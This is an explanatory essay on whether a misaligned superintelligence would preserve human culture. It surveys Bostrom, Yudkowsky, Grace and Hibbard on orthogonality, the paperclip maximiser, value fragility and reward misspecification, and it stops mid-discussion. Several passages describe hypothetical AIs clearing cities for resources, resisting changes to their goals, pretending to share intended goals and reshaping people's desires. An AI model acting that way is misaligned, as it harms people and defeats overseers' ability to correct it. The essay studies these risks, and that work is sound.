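# Would a Misaligned Superintelligence Value Human Culture?

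## The question and the distinctions it depends on

People who argue that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity usually assume that the system responsible would not value people or anything they have made. They have in mind a misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain, and it is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers intended in ways that matter to people. On the standard account, such a system would destroy humanity and human culture as a by-product of pursuing something else. Critics reply that a system this intelligent would almost certainly recognize the value of people and their works, or would at least find some reason to keep them.

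Suppose a misaligned superintelligence already controls the Earth. It runs the power stations and factories, and no government can switch it off. It could use the land under a national library for computing equipment. It could also dam a river for electricity, flooding a valley where four hundred people speak a language spoken nowhere else. Why would it spare the library, the language, or the four hundred people?

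In July 2023, soon after founding the AI company xAI, Elon Musk said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than people (Fortune, 2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI would keep humanity only if humans were the best way to satisfy some preference it has, and that for almost any preference one can imagine, humans are not. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an Oxford University Press blog essay, lists four attitudes a vastly superior being might take to people (treasure, tolerate, ignore, eradicate) and notes that Western thinkers long raised the same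 question about gods, angels and extraterrestrials.

Musk's answer, if it works at all, seems to apply to the people in the valley. It is less clear whether it applies to the library, and it leaves open whether the people would go on living as they like. Much of the disagreement on this subject comes from failing to separate these questions.

### The terms

In these arguments, a superintelligence is dangerous because its abilities are broad. An ordinary chess program beats every human player, but Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that it has no information about anything beyond the board, including what the pieces look like. It could not take over a village, let alone the Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they quote, requires superiority to humans in virtually every domain of interest. The definition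 leaves open whether the machine has conscious experience, and therefore whether it could enjoy a song or mourn the loss of a language.

Developers can misalign an AI by rewarding the wrong thing, much as a call centre does when it pays staff by the number of calls they finish. The managers want solved problems, but staff soon learn to hang up on difficult customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake in AI development goal misspecification. It also describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. Neither failure has to produce an AI that dislikes people, and a misaligned AI might even be devoted to people in a way they would find unbearable.

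An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else the agent wants. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out; people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. The two kinds of goal can lead to the same behavior for a long time. If one student keeps her textbooks because she loves them and another keeps the same books because he has an exam in June, their shelves will look the same until the exam is over. Similarly, an AI that kept the national library only to extract facts from it would have no reason to keep it after extracting them.

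Indifference means having final goals that give humans and their works no weight, positive or negative. A road crew, for example, can pave over clover without having anything against it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about humans at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". His earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, opens with Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

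Indifference differs from contempt, though the two are easily confused. A critic who pans a novel has judged it to be bad, whereas someone who uses it to wedge a door open has made no judgement of it and might, if asked, describe its merits fairly. An indifferent AI could also have instrumental reasons to keep people for as long as they were useful to it.

### What it would mean to preserve a culture

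The machine might do at least three things in the valley that someone could describe as preserving its culture.

It could scan every document, film the festivals, record the four hundred speakers for a year, and then build the dam. This is preservation of records, in which texts, artworks, recordings or brain scans survive but the living people and their communities do not.

Or it could build the dam elsewhere and keep the villagers, with their language and festivals, under its management. This outcome is managed survival. An open-air museum does something similar when it employs people in costume to churn butter by hand. The butter and the skill are real, but the museum's managers decide what gets made and when the dairy closes.

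Or it could leave the villagers alone, free to continue, change or abandon their culture, which we can call free continuation. The villagers would then have what Bengio and colleagues call collective autonomy, a group's real ability to form its own beliefs, values and aims and to act on them, without undue outside pressure and with worthwhile options.

Records of a language can survive after people stop using it, as happened with Ubykh, a Caucasian language with some 80 consonants. Its last native speaker, Tevfik Esenç, died in Turkey in October 1992. When he finished his work with the linguist Georges Charachidzé, who died in 2010, he told him, "You are now the Ubykh language." The French scholar Georges Dumézil had recorded Esenç in 1968 telling a story called "Eating Fish Makes You Clever". Anyone can now listen to it and read Dumézil's handwritten notes in the Pangloss Collection, an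 open archive of endangered and little-documented languages. According to *Endangered linguistic heritage*, an announcement by the French national research organisation CNRS, the archive holds more than 3,600 recordings in 170 languages, 780 hours in all, nearly half of them with transcriptions and annotations. Ubykh is well preserved for a language without a written tradition, but no child learns it from a grandparent, and nobody argues in it or coins new words.

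The Ubykh people survived the loss of their language. Esenç left five children, and Ubykh families still live in Turkey, speaking Turkish and Circassian languages other than Ubykh. So a people can also survive while one of its central practices exists only on tape, and we can infer rather little about the fate of human culture from a promise that an AI would "keep humans alive".

Records still have value. CNRS describes the loss of such data as a "second death" for a language that is already extinct. Records help a language most when living people can use them. Simon (2026), in *Linguist finds oldest Louisiana Creole recordings, offering hope to save the language*, reported that newly found tapes might be the key to preserving the endangered American language. But even when a community remains, a language loses something when its last fluent speaker dies. O'Malley (2026), in *Passing of sole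 fluent Ditidaht speaker leaves void in Nuu-chah-nulth language*, reported the death in July 2026 of Michael Thompson, the only fluent speaker of the Ditidaht dialect in British Columbia. Dr. Bernice Touchie told her that the language would change drastically once children no longer heard everyday speech, with its pronunciation, accent and body language.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same distinction to a superintelligence in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of their supplement. They write that an AI that cared about its own history might preserve human brains "in amber", or store a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged. They count that as a bad outcome. They also mention that the AI might occasionally run emulations, working computer copies of human minds, in a controlled setting. This case is harder to classify. A stored brain scan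 is a record, but if the AI runs it and the result is a person (philosophers disagree about that), the case looks more like a grim form of managed survival.

Managed survival could take many forms. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares give three illustrations, which they do not present as forecasts. One AI governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however badly those values come to fit. Another lets people grow and change but steers the changes towards its own odd preferences. A third preserves a version of humanity that it has edited to be more palatable. In all three, people are still alive and still practise customs.

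The three outcomes can't be ranked neatly by how much they preserve, because free people let parts of their culture go. The valley's grandchildren might move to the city and stop speaking the language within two generations, whereas a sufficiently determined manager could keep every festival exactly as it was. Someone who prefers free continuation cares about who decides as well as what lasts.

### Understanding a value and holding it

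An atheist historian can explain Calvin's doctrine of predestination so accurately that a Calvinist would accept every line. Much of the dispute about superintelligence depends on whether a machine could similarly understand everything humans value without valuing it.

The historian knows what other people revered and what they would have died for. A machine with the same kind of knowledge could predict which buildings a city's people would grieve over and explain why. It is another step to judge that the believers were right, and that the cathedral is worth keeping whatever anyone feels about it. Even that judgement may not move the person who makes it. A smoker can sincerely think he ought to stop and still light another cigarette. Philosophers call this weakness of the will, and Müller and Cannon bring it up when they consider whether a superintelligence might have moral insight without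 moral motivation.

"The machine would understand human worth" can mean that it could describe what people value, or that it would judge those things to be valuable. Caring about them is different from both, since it means giving them weight among its final goals. Philosophers have long disagreed about how closely judging and caring are connected. David Hume, as Bostrom summarises him, held that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Kant, on Müller and Cannon's reading, held that greater rationality brings both clearer moral insight and a better motive to follow it. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it.

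### The argument from capability

The critics' reply to the standard account can now take a more exact form. The argument from capability runs as follows.

1. An AI able to overpower humanity would have to surpass people in nearly every kind of thinking.
2. Reasoning about what is valuable is one kind of thinking, so such an AI would understand what humans and their works are worth at least as well as people do. (In dispute: the step from general ability to moral understanding.)
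3. Humans and their works are in fact worth keeping.
4. An AI that understood this would act on it, even at some cost to its other goals. (In dispute: the step from moral understanding to action.)
5. Therefore an AI able to overpower humanity would not destroy humanity or its culture.

The forum post *The Superwisdom Thesis* states the argument bluntly, predicting that superintelligence will preserve humanity "not from sentiment but from objective recognition of value". Müller and Cannon make a related but more careful argument, based on an ambiguity they find in the word "intelligence".

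"Understand" in premise 2 must have the stronger of its two meanings. If the AI only knows what people treasure, as the historian does, premise 4 does not apply. Premise 3 usually goes unstated because hardly anyone in the debate wants to deny it, but the argument needs it. Another forum post, *moral extension risk*, describes a superintelligence that answers everyday moral questions, such as those about kicking puppies or funding hospitals, much as people would, yet concludes that a better form of sentient life could exist in humanity's place. Premise 4 is also stronger than moral internalism, which implies only some motivation. A machine slightly inclined to spare the valley but much more inclined to build the dam would still build it.

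People can doubt the catastrophe without using this argument, and Musk's answer does not use it. His hope depends on the machine being curious, which is a claim about its goals and doesn't require it to have moral insight. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the case for AI risk he denied, Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Defenders of the argument from capability have to establish both disputed steps for misaligned machines. Showing that a well-designed superintelligence would value human culture doesn't help, because the debate is about misaligned ones. Defenders also have to specify which kind of preservation the conclusion supports, since a machine could accept premise 3 and decide that a very good archive was enough.

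Their opponents need only one of the two steps to fail, though how much they must show depends on what they want to claim. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence *could not* be indifferent to human worth. For this they use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom presents it as a claim about logical possibility, and adds that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. To show that the library and the valley are *likely* to be lost, the opponents also need reasons to think that the machines people actually build would lack the relevant concern, and that no other motive would lead those machines to leave the valley alone.

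## 1988 to 2014: from machines as heirs of human culture to the paperclip maximiser

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was fairly cheerful about his expectation that machines would replace people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots as intelligent as humans would be common within fifty years and would then surpass their makers. He thought of them as humanity's offspring because people would build them and pass on their knowledge to them. Human culture has always needed human bodies to carry it from one generation to the next, but Moravec expected machines to take over that role and develop the culture much faster than biology allows. People would live off the machines' labour for a time and then, like elderly parents, fade away. For those who didn't want this, he described an operation in which a robot surgeon moves a mind into a computer, one thin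 layer of brain at a time.

Moravec's machines might go on speaking the valley's endangered language after its four hundred villagers were gone. They would coin words and quarrel in it, which no archive can do. Whether the villagers' culture had survived would depend on whether a culture belongs to the people who live it. Moravec also assumed that the machines would want to inherit human culture. A daughter who grew up on a farm may know every field by name and still sell the land to a developer. Machines that had learned everything from people might not want to carry on their culture either.

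### A machine that would find out what is right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known believers in the danger, also started out hopeful. He described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he writes that he often heard his parents rank experience above intelligence, and concluded that people who played intelligence down did not understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design smarter machines in quick succession. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He reasoned that he had worked out his own moral code by thinking, and that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He decided that superintelligence would bring "supermorality"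 with it.

By 1997 he had something closer to a proof, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let p be the probability that life has some meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others. If life has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of any action is therefore p times its value if life has meaning, so we may as well act as if it does. People have argued for millennia about what that meaning is, and a superintelligence could find out, so he concluded that people should build one.

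He answered warnings that the machine would wipe out humanity by arguing that either doing so was right, or nothing was right or wrong and there was no moral reason to heed the warning. This leaves out the case that worries people most, in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine recognises this but does it anyway.

Bostrom pointed out the gap at the time. In an email to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, Yudkowsky (1998) quotes him as saying that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to tell good from bad, but that whether it would be moved by this knowledge is another question. Bostrom wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wrote that an AI with a crude definition of "human" might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to upload their minds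 or even relieve their boredom. He wanted programmers to make the AI seek correct answers, whatever those turned out to be, and argued that making sure it was kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

In 2000 Yudkowsky began working full-time on how to write a morality into an AI, as he recounts in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. At first he treated this as a contingency plan, which let him reconsider his views gradually without having to give them up. But a programmer has to know what to write, and Yudkowsky could not explain where a machine would get a procedure for discovering morality if nobody gave it one, or how it would recognise the answer.

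He came to think that he had misunderstood the word "should". He had taken it to be compelling in itself, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he attributes the mistake to equating "universally compelling argument" with "right". If "right" means whatever would persuade every possible mind, a superintelligence will do what is right, provided that such arguments exist. But someone who says that burning down a library is wrong isn't predicting that every possible mind would agree, and she would still think it wrong after meeting a mind that didn't care.

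Yudkowsky warns readers not to trust his memory of his old reasoning too much, but the 1998 email supports his account on the main points. His change of mind doesn't refute the argument from capability, since someone else might have a better explanation of why moral truth would motivate a machine. But it does show how easy it is to assume that a machine that knew the moral truth would act on it, without noticing that this is an assumption.

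### The paperclip maximiser

A few years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave his side of that exchange its lasting example, a superintelligence that makes paperclips. He first uses paperclips to illustrate a completely arbitrary goal, and adds that a superintelligence with such a goal "would resist with all its might" any attempt to change it. Later he imagines how this could happen. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

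In the same paper, Bostrom concedes much to the critics. He writes that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people can, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. He proposes that designers could use this ability by asking the machine to work out what they would have wanted after long reflection, instead of spelling out a goal in detail. His example therefore doesn't assume that the machine fails to understand morality. He still concludes that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could help them survive other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology.

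The AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky with the first mention of the paperclip maximiser, on the Extropians list. Many readers took the idea to be about an AI whose owners order it to make paperclips and get more than they wanted. That would be a failure of outer alignment, in which people give the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people aim for some other goal and the AI's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to a human. The idea was renamed because a training process might produce an AI that pursues tiny molecular squiggles, even though nobody would ask for them.

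Two of Bostrom's versions are closer to the popular reading. In the 2003 version, programmers botch the AI's design, and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), someone gives a factory-management AI the final goal of maximising paperclip production. A better order, such as one to make paperclips but leave museums alone, might help if the order is at fault. But if training has produced the wrong goal, the machine isn't following anyone's order, and it would understand a rule about museums without caring about it.

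The goal need not be trivial. An AI whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising every human being. One whose only goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might convert all the matter it could reach into computers. An AI that counted smiles as a measure of happiness might rearrange people's faces, or cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This last machine is misaligned but not quite indifferent to humans, since its goal involves human faces.

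A modest target may not help either. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI has no better use for its resources, it keeps checking and acquiring the means to do so.

### A city scored in paperclips

Suppose a paperclip maximiser finds a city with a million residents and forty museums. It can build its factories on the plain outside and leave the city alone, or it can clear the city as well and melt it down. If the city contains ten tonnes of steel per resident and a paperclip weighs one gram, clearing the city yields ten trillion extra paperclips. A 25-kilogram suit of armour from the history museum accounts for 25,000 of them.

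The machine scores each plan as follows:

score = (1 × paperclips) + (0 × museums) + (0 × residents)

| | Leave the city | Clear the city |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips (trillions) | 500 | 510 |
| Museums still open | 40 | 0 |
| Residents alive | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Score (trillions) | 500 | 510 |

The paperclip maximiser clears the city, and would do so even for one extra paperclip, because it places no value on what would be lost. It would photograph the paintings first only if the photographs led to more paperclips.

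Giving this machine more knowledge of art history doesn't change the result. It may know which painting the residents would run into a fire to save, but that knowledge affects the score only if it affects the number of paperclips. Suppose the machine predicts that the residents will defend their city, and that the fighting will reduce its output by twelve trillion paperclips. Clearing the city now scores 498, so the machine leaves it alone. If it later builds better weapons and the loss from fighting falls to two trillion, clearing scores 508 and the machine clears the city. Bostrom gives the same warning about an AI that wants to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that serves its goal, but in a changed situation its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn".

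The example shows that one can describe, without contradiction, a powerful planner that gives culture no weight. But whoever sets up such a table chooses the zeros, so the example doesn't show how often real developers would end up with them. A critic may also deny that such a planner is possible, on the grounds that a machine that truly understood the museums' worth could not keep giving them zero weight, however its makers had set it up. Answering this objection requires a separate argument.

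### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis in a paper that describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Yudkowsky had already made a similar claim in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, where he wrote that the possible designs include a mind with almost any logically consistent property imaginable.

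Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. This skill doesn't seem to depend on what the ends are. A satellite navigation system will find the quickest way to a hospital or to a bank that its user plans to rob. Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, thought the word "intelligence" carried too many associations and suggested "efficiency" instead. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions by claiming only that "more or less" any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

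The obvious objection is that enough intelligence would bring true moral beliefs, and that these beliefs would motivate the agent to act on them. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might be motivated to spare museums, for example, but much more strongly motivated to make paperclips. An extremely intelligent agent could also never acquire the motivating beliefs, or it might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires, yet still steer the world very effectively towards some outcome.

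Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, a superintelligence might lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully.

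Defining intelligence as planning skill makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend but less surprising. Bostrom justifies the definition on the grounds that planning skill is what matters for predicting what a machine will do to the world, whether or not philosophers would call the machine rational. Someone who defends the argument from capability therefore has to show that a machine couldn't plan well enough to overpower humanity without also acquiring moral insight and the motive to act on it, which is much harder to show than that wise people tend to be good.

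Bostrom lists some traits people associate with wisdom, including scientific curiosity, concern for others and "a taste for refined culture". He concludes that nobody can simply assume a superintelligence would have them, but that people might manage to build one that did.

### Why a machine would keep its goals

Under a few assumptions about how a superintelligence makes decisions, it would keep the goal it started with, even a foolish one. This argument, called goal preservation, is the standard reply to the idea that a superintelligence would notice its goal was foolish and choose a better one.

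1. The machine compares its options by how well each one serves the final goal it has now.
2. Changing that goal is one of its options.
3. If it changes the goal, it will later work towards something else, and the present goal will usually do worse.
4. So, judged by the present goal, changing usually scores lower than staying the same.
5. The machine therefore has an instrumental reason to keep its goal, and to stop other people from changing it.

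Suppose an engineer offers the paperclip maximiser an upgrade that would make it care about museums enough to give up ten trillion paperclips for them. With the upgrade, it would leave the city alone and produce 500 trillion paperclips, compared with 510 trillion without it. The machine declines because its current goal counts only paperclips. Its upgraded self would be glad of the change and might look back on the old goal with horror, but neither reaction affects the decision. The machine could decline even if it understood the engineer and did not think museums were worthless. The mathematician Olle Häggström later examined how this reasoning bears on moral realism.

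In 2003 Bostrom had used the argument to reassure people. He wrote that a friend who wants to turn himself into someone who will hurt you isn't really your friend, so a superintelligence that begins with a friendly top goal should stay friendly. By the same reasoning, a machine that cares about museums from the start should keep caring about them.

An agent may sometimes have reason to change its goals. If others can inspect them, potential partners might refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't value keeping its promises. The agent may want to please someone who cares about its goals, or it may have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. Bostrom also notes that an agent may delete part of its goals if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to justify. A machine that cares about museums only under rare conditions might lose that concern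 in this way.

People often let their values drift, and sometimes change them on purpose. A couple who don't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that humans have too many competing drives for the argument to apply cleanly, and may have no top goal. He claimed only that it holds for a superintelligence with a definite goal structure and a clearly identifiable top goal.

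Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that perfect maximisation is computationally impossible, so any physical system will fall short of it, some perhaps by a long way. She imagines a household robot built from a huge collection of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, go north" and "if hands are low and body is in the kitchen, raise hands to waist". It could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for new ways to do so or trying to make its behaviour more consistent. Such a robot would not have the kind of reason described above to resist a change to its programming. Grace thinks economic pressure could favour systems well short of full maximisation if maximisers kept producing results their users didn't want. She acknowledges some pressure in the other direction, because a system that works out its own strategy saves its owner from having to do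 it.

### From possible to likely

None of this shows that the first superintelligence will be anything like a paperclip maximiser. The thesis concerns only what is logically possible. Similarly, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, says that the answers to objections in Bostrom's book depend on the assumption that a machine's final goals *could be* stable and overwhelming.

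Critics have charged that people who worry about AI slide between this modest claim, that an intelligent machine might have almost any goal, and a far bolder one, that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. If the bolder claim were true, building a superintelligence would amount to picking a goal at random from a vast set in which very few are compatible with human life. The critics say that these people defend the modest claim when challenged, then talk as though the bolder one were true. The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion, since statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated".

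The texts give the charge some support. Bostrom's 2012 paper defends the modest claim, but it also asserts, with very little argument, that an AI with a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be *easier* to build than one with human-like values. That assertion needs evidence about engineering, because it predicts what engineers will find difficult.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form holds that some possible design for an agent would pursue paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that its goal makes it no harder to build than the task of making paperclips requires. The strong form therefore rules out the hope that a machine with a foolish goal would have a defect that limited its power, but it does not predict which machines people will build.

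The thesis alone doesn't yield a forecast, which also depends on how developers choose and instil goals. Nearly all developers want machines that people can live with, so they don't choose goals at random. If such machines prove only slightly harder to build than the alternatives, most superintelligences might turn out fairly humane, even though paperclip maximisers remain possible. Some writers now argue that language models break the link between the thesis and the danger because they learn from human writing. But developers' good intentions guarantee little if training tends to produce goals that nobody intended, as in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story.

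### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals. On this view, even if developers aim at human values and get close, the result may be worth almost nothing.

His main example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. Suppose it's planning three evenings, and a certain concert is worth 100, dinner with old friends 99, and a new play 98. People tire of repetition, so suppose that for them each repeat is worth half as much as the time before. Three concerts are then worth 100 + 50 + 25, or 175, while one of each evening is worth 297. Without boredom, three concerts are worth 300, so the mind books the concert all three times, and if it were planning the whole future, it would book the same concert every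 evening.

Such a mind loves music, friendship and theatre almost exactly as we do, yet its future contains only one concert. Other music and plays are missing because the mind ranks that concert higher every time it chooses, not because anyone has destroyed or banned them.

Capable agents need to explore, since one that tries the same thing forever may miss something better. Yudkowsky argues that most maximisers would explore only while the expected gains justified it, and would then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would test new alloys until further testing wasn't worth the steel. Many people feel that any intelligent being would get bored, but Yudkowsky thinks that wanting novelty for its own sake is a separate trait, which evolution happened to give humans. *In Praise of Boredom* names this trait, sympathy and consciousness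 as the three qualities whose loss would most reduce the value of the future.

Yudkowsky gives two other cases. One mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things the feelings are about, so it feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The other makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to experience them. He says he doesn't know whether this second kind of mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one fatal omission, not that every omission would be fatal.

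Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share, so he isn't objecting to everything unlike ourselves. He would presumably welcome Moravec's mind children too, if they cared about more than a single repeated experience. But he denies that such heirs will appear by themselves once people stop trying to pass on their values. In 1998 he had used the horror of endless boredom as a reason not to give an AI human values, but by 2009 he was using a closely related horror as a reason to give it all of them.

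Grace doubts that the examples show value to be fragile in any sense that matters. Each one removes a single component of human value entirely. Human faces are fragile by that standard too, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a machine that has learned from many photographs rarely does. Almost none of the computer-generated portraits Grace saw on one website had anything blatantly wrong with them. She suggests that leaving out boredom is the sort of mistake people make when they write down human values by hand, which was closer to the plan in 2009. A system that learns from many examples should make smaller errors, spread more evenly.

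She adds that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. If an AI's values fell within that range, the result needn't be worse than leaving the future to some other human. So even if developers can't align an AI perfectly, they still need to know how close they can get and how close is close enough.

But the comparison with faces has a weakness. A portrait generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest. If its learned idea of value is slightly wrong somewhere, it will tend to find the things that the error makes it overrate, including things far from its training data, where the error may be large even if it is small on average. A system could also learn what people value without wanting it. Grace acknowledges a version of this problem, in which training might produce a system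 that understands its situation and only pretends to share the intended goals. Its real goals could then be almost anything, so her optimism depends on avoiding such systems.

She also says she finds it hard to describe a slight error that would be catastrophic, and offers a few candidates without much conviction. One is an AI that notices how rarely people change things, infers that they want the world kept much as it is, and crushes every attempt to improve it. In the city with forty museums, it would keep all forty open and let nobody start another.

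## 2001 to 2023: the objection that no machine could be so clever and so foolish

One early proposal for giving a machine good goals relied on examples instead of rules. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that rules such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are bound to be ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He wanted a machine's primary emotion to be love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones as their reward signal, so that the complex machines would repeat whatever made people happy.

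Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each of her children. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give the machines any interests of their own.

### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky thought the proposal would end in disaster even if everyone meant well. In a message of May 2003, quoted and answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he predicted that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine just as well as happy people. The design would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins. His later, better-known version is a galaxy covered with molecule-sized smiling faces.

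In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is trivial, and that the hard part is deciding which of them count as smiles. There are 2⁴, or 16, black-and-white pictures two pixels wide and two pixels high, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, the other six could still go either way, so 2⁶, or 64, sortings agree with every label. Yudkowsky's own example is a picture 256 pixels on a side. The number of possible pictures is 2 to the power 65,536, and the number of possible sortings is 2 to the power of *that* number. No realistic set of labels comes close to picking out one sorting, so how the machine sorts the unlabelled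 pictures depends on how it generalises, which may not be how its teacher would.

He illustrates the problem with a story that he says may not be true. The US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It does perfectly on photographs the researchers held back from training, but then fails the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

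So a superintelligence could see that a molecular smiley is not a face, but in Hibbard's design its reward comes from a recogniser that a simpler machine learned earlier, and that recogniser might respond to both. Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognisers more accurate than people. This is a fair reply to the example, and one reader of Yudkowsky's post called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples he could have chosen. But Yudkowsky also considered a recogniser that agreed with Hibbard about every face. A machine with that recogniser would still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them.

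Hibbard eventually found a similar fault in his own revised proposal, which had the machine value people's long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but now considered it moot.

A machine could make the error he conceded without being confused about what satisfaction is. In the valley with the endangered language, it might alter the four hundred villagers until all they wanted was a warm room. They would be alive and would sincerely report that their lives were going well, but the festivals would stop because nobody cared to hold them.

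### The singularity paradox

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, named this apparent contradiction the singularity paradox in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012). He defined it as the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Such a machine, if ordered to make all people happy, could kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. It could also lobotomise people, surgically fix smiles on their faces, or give them a daily cocktail of cocaine, ecstasy and other drugs. Any human would know that the order meant something more like good health, loving relationships and new entertainment.

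Yampolskiy took the danger seriously and reviewed dozens of proposed remedies, but his wording helps the critics, because a machine with no common sense about people would be bad at predicting, bargaining with and deceiving them, and would probably struggle to overpower them. He gave a better answer when he returned to the objection in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI. He wrote that an AI could be a very powerful optimiser without being aligned with humanity's goals. Such a machine may have plenty of common sense and use it to pursue other goals.

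### The machine that understands the order

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, had been pressing Hibbard's objection in online arguments. If a machine could not tell maximising human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip, he wrote, it would be just as confused about which end of a weapon to point at its enemy. A machine that confused throughout its development would never have become powerful.

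Rob Bensinger replied in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfill his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that the machine can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help him, and that nobody built it to hate him, so the disaster is impossible. He overlooks the possibility that the machine understood his request but did not care about it.

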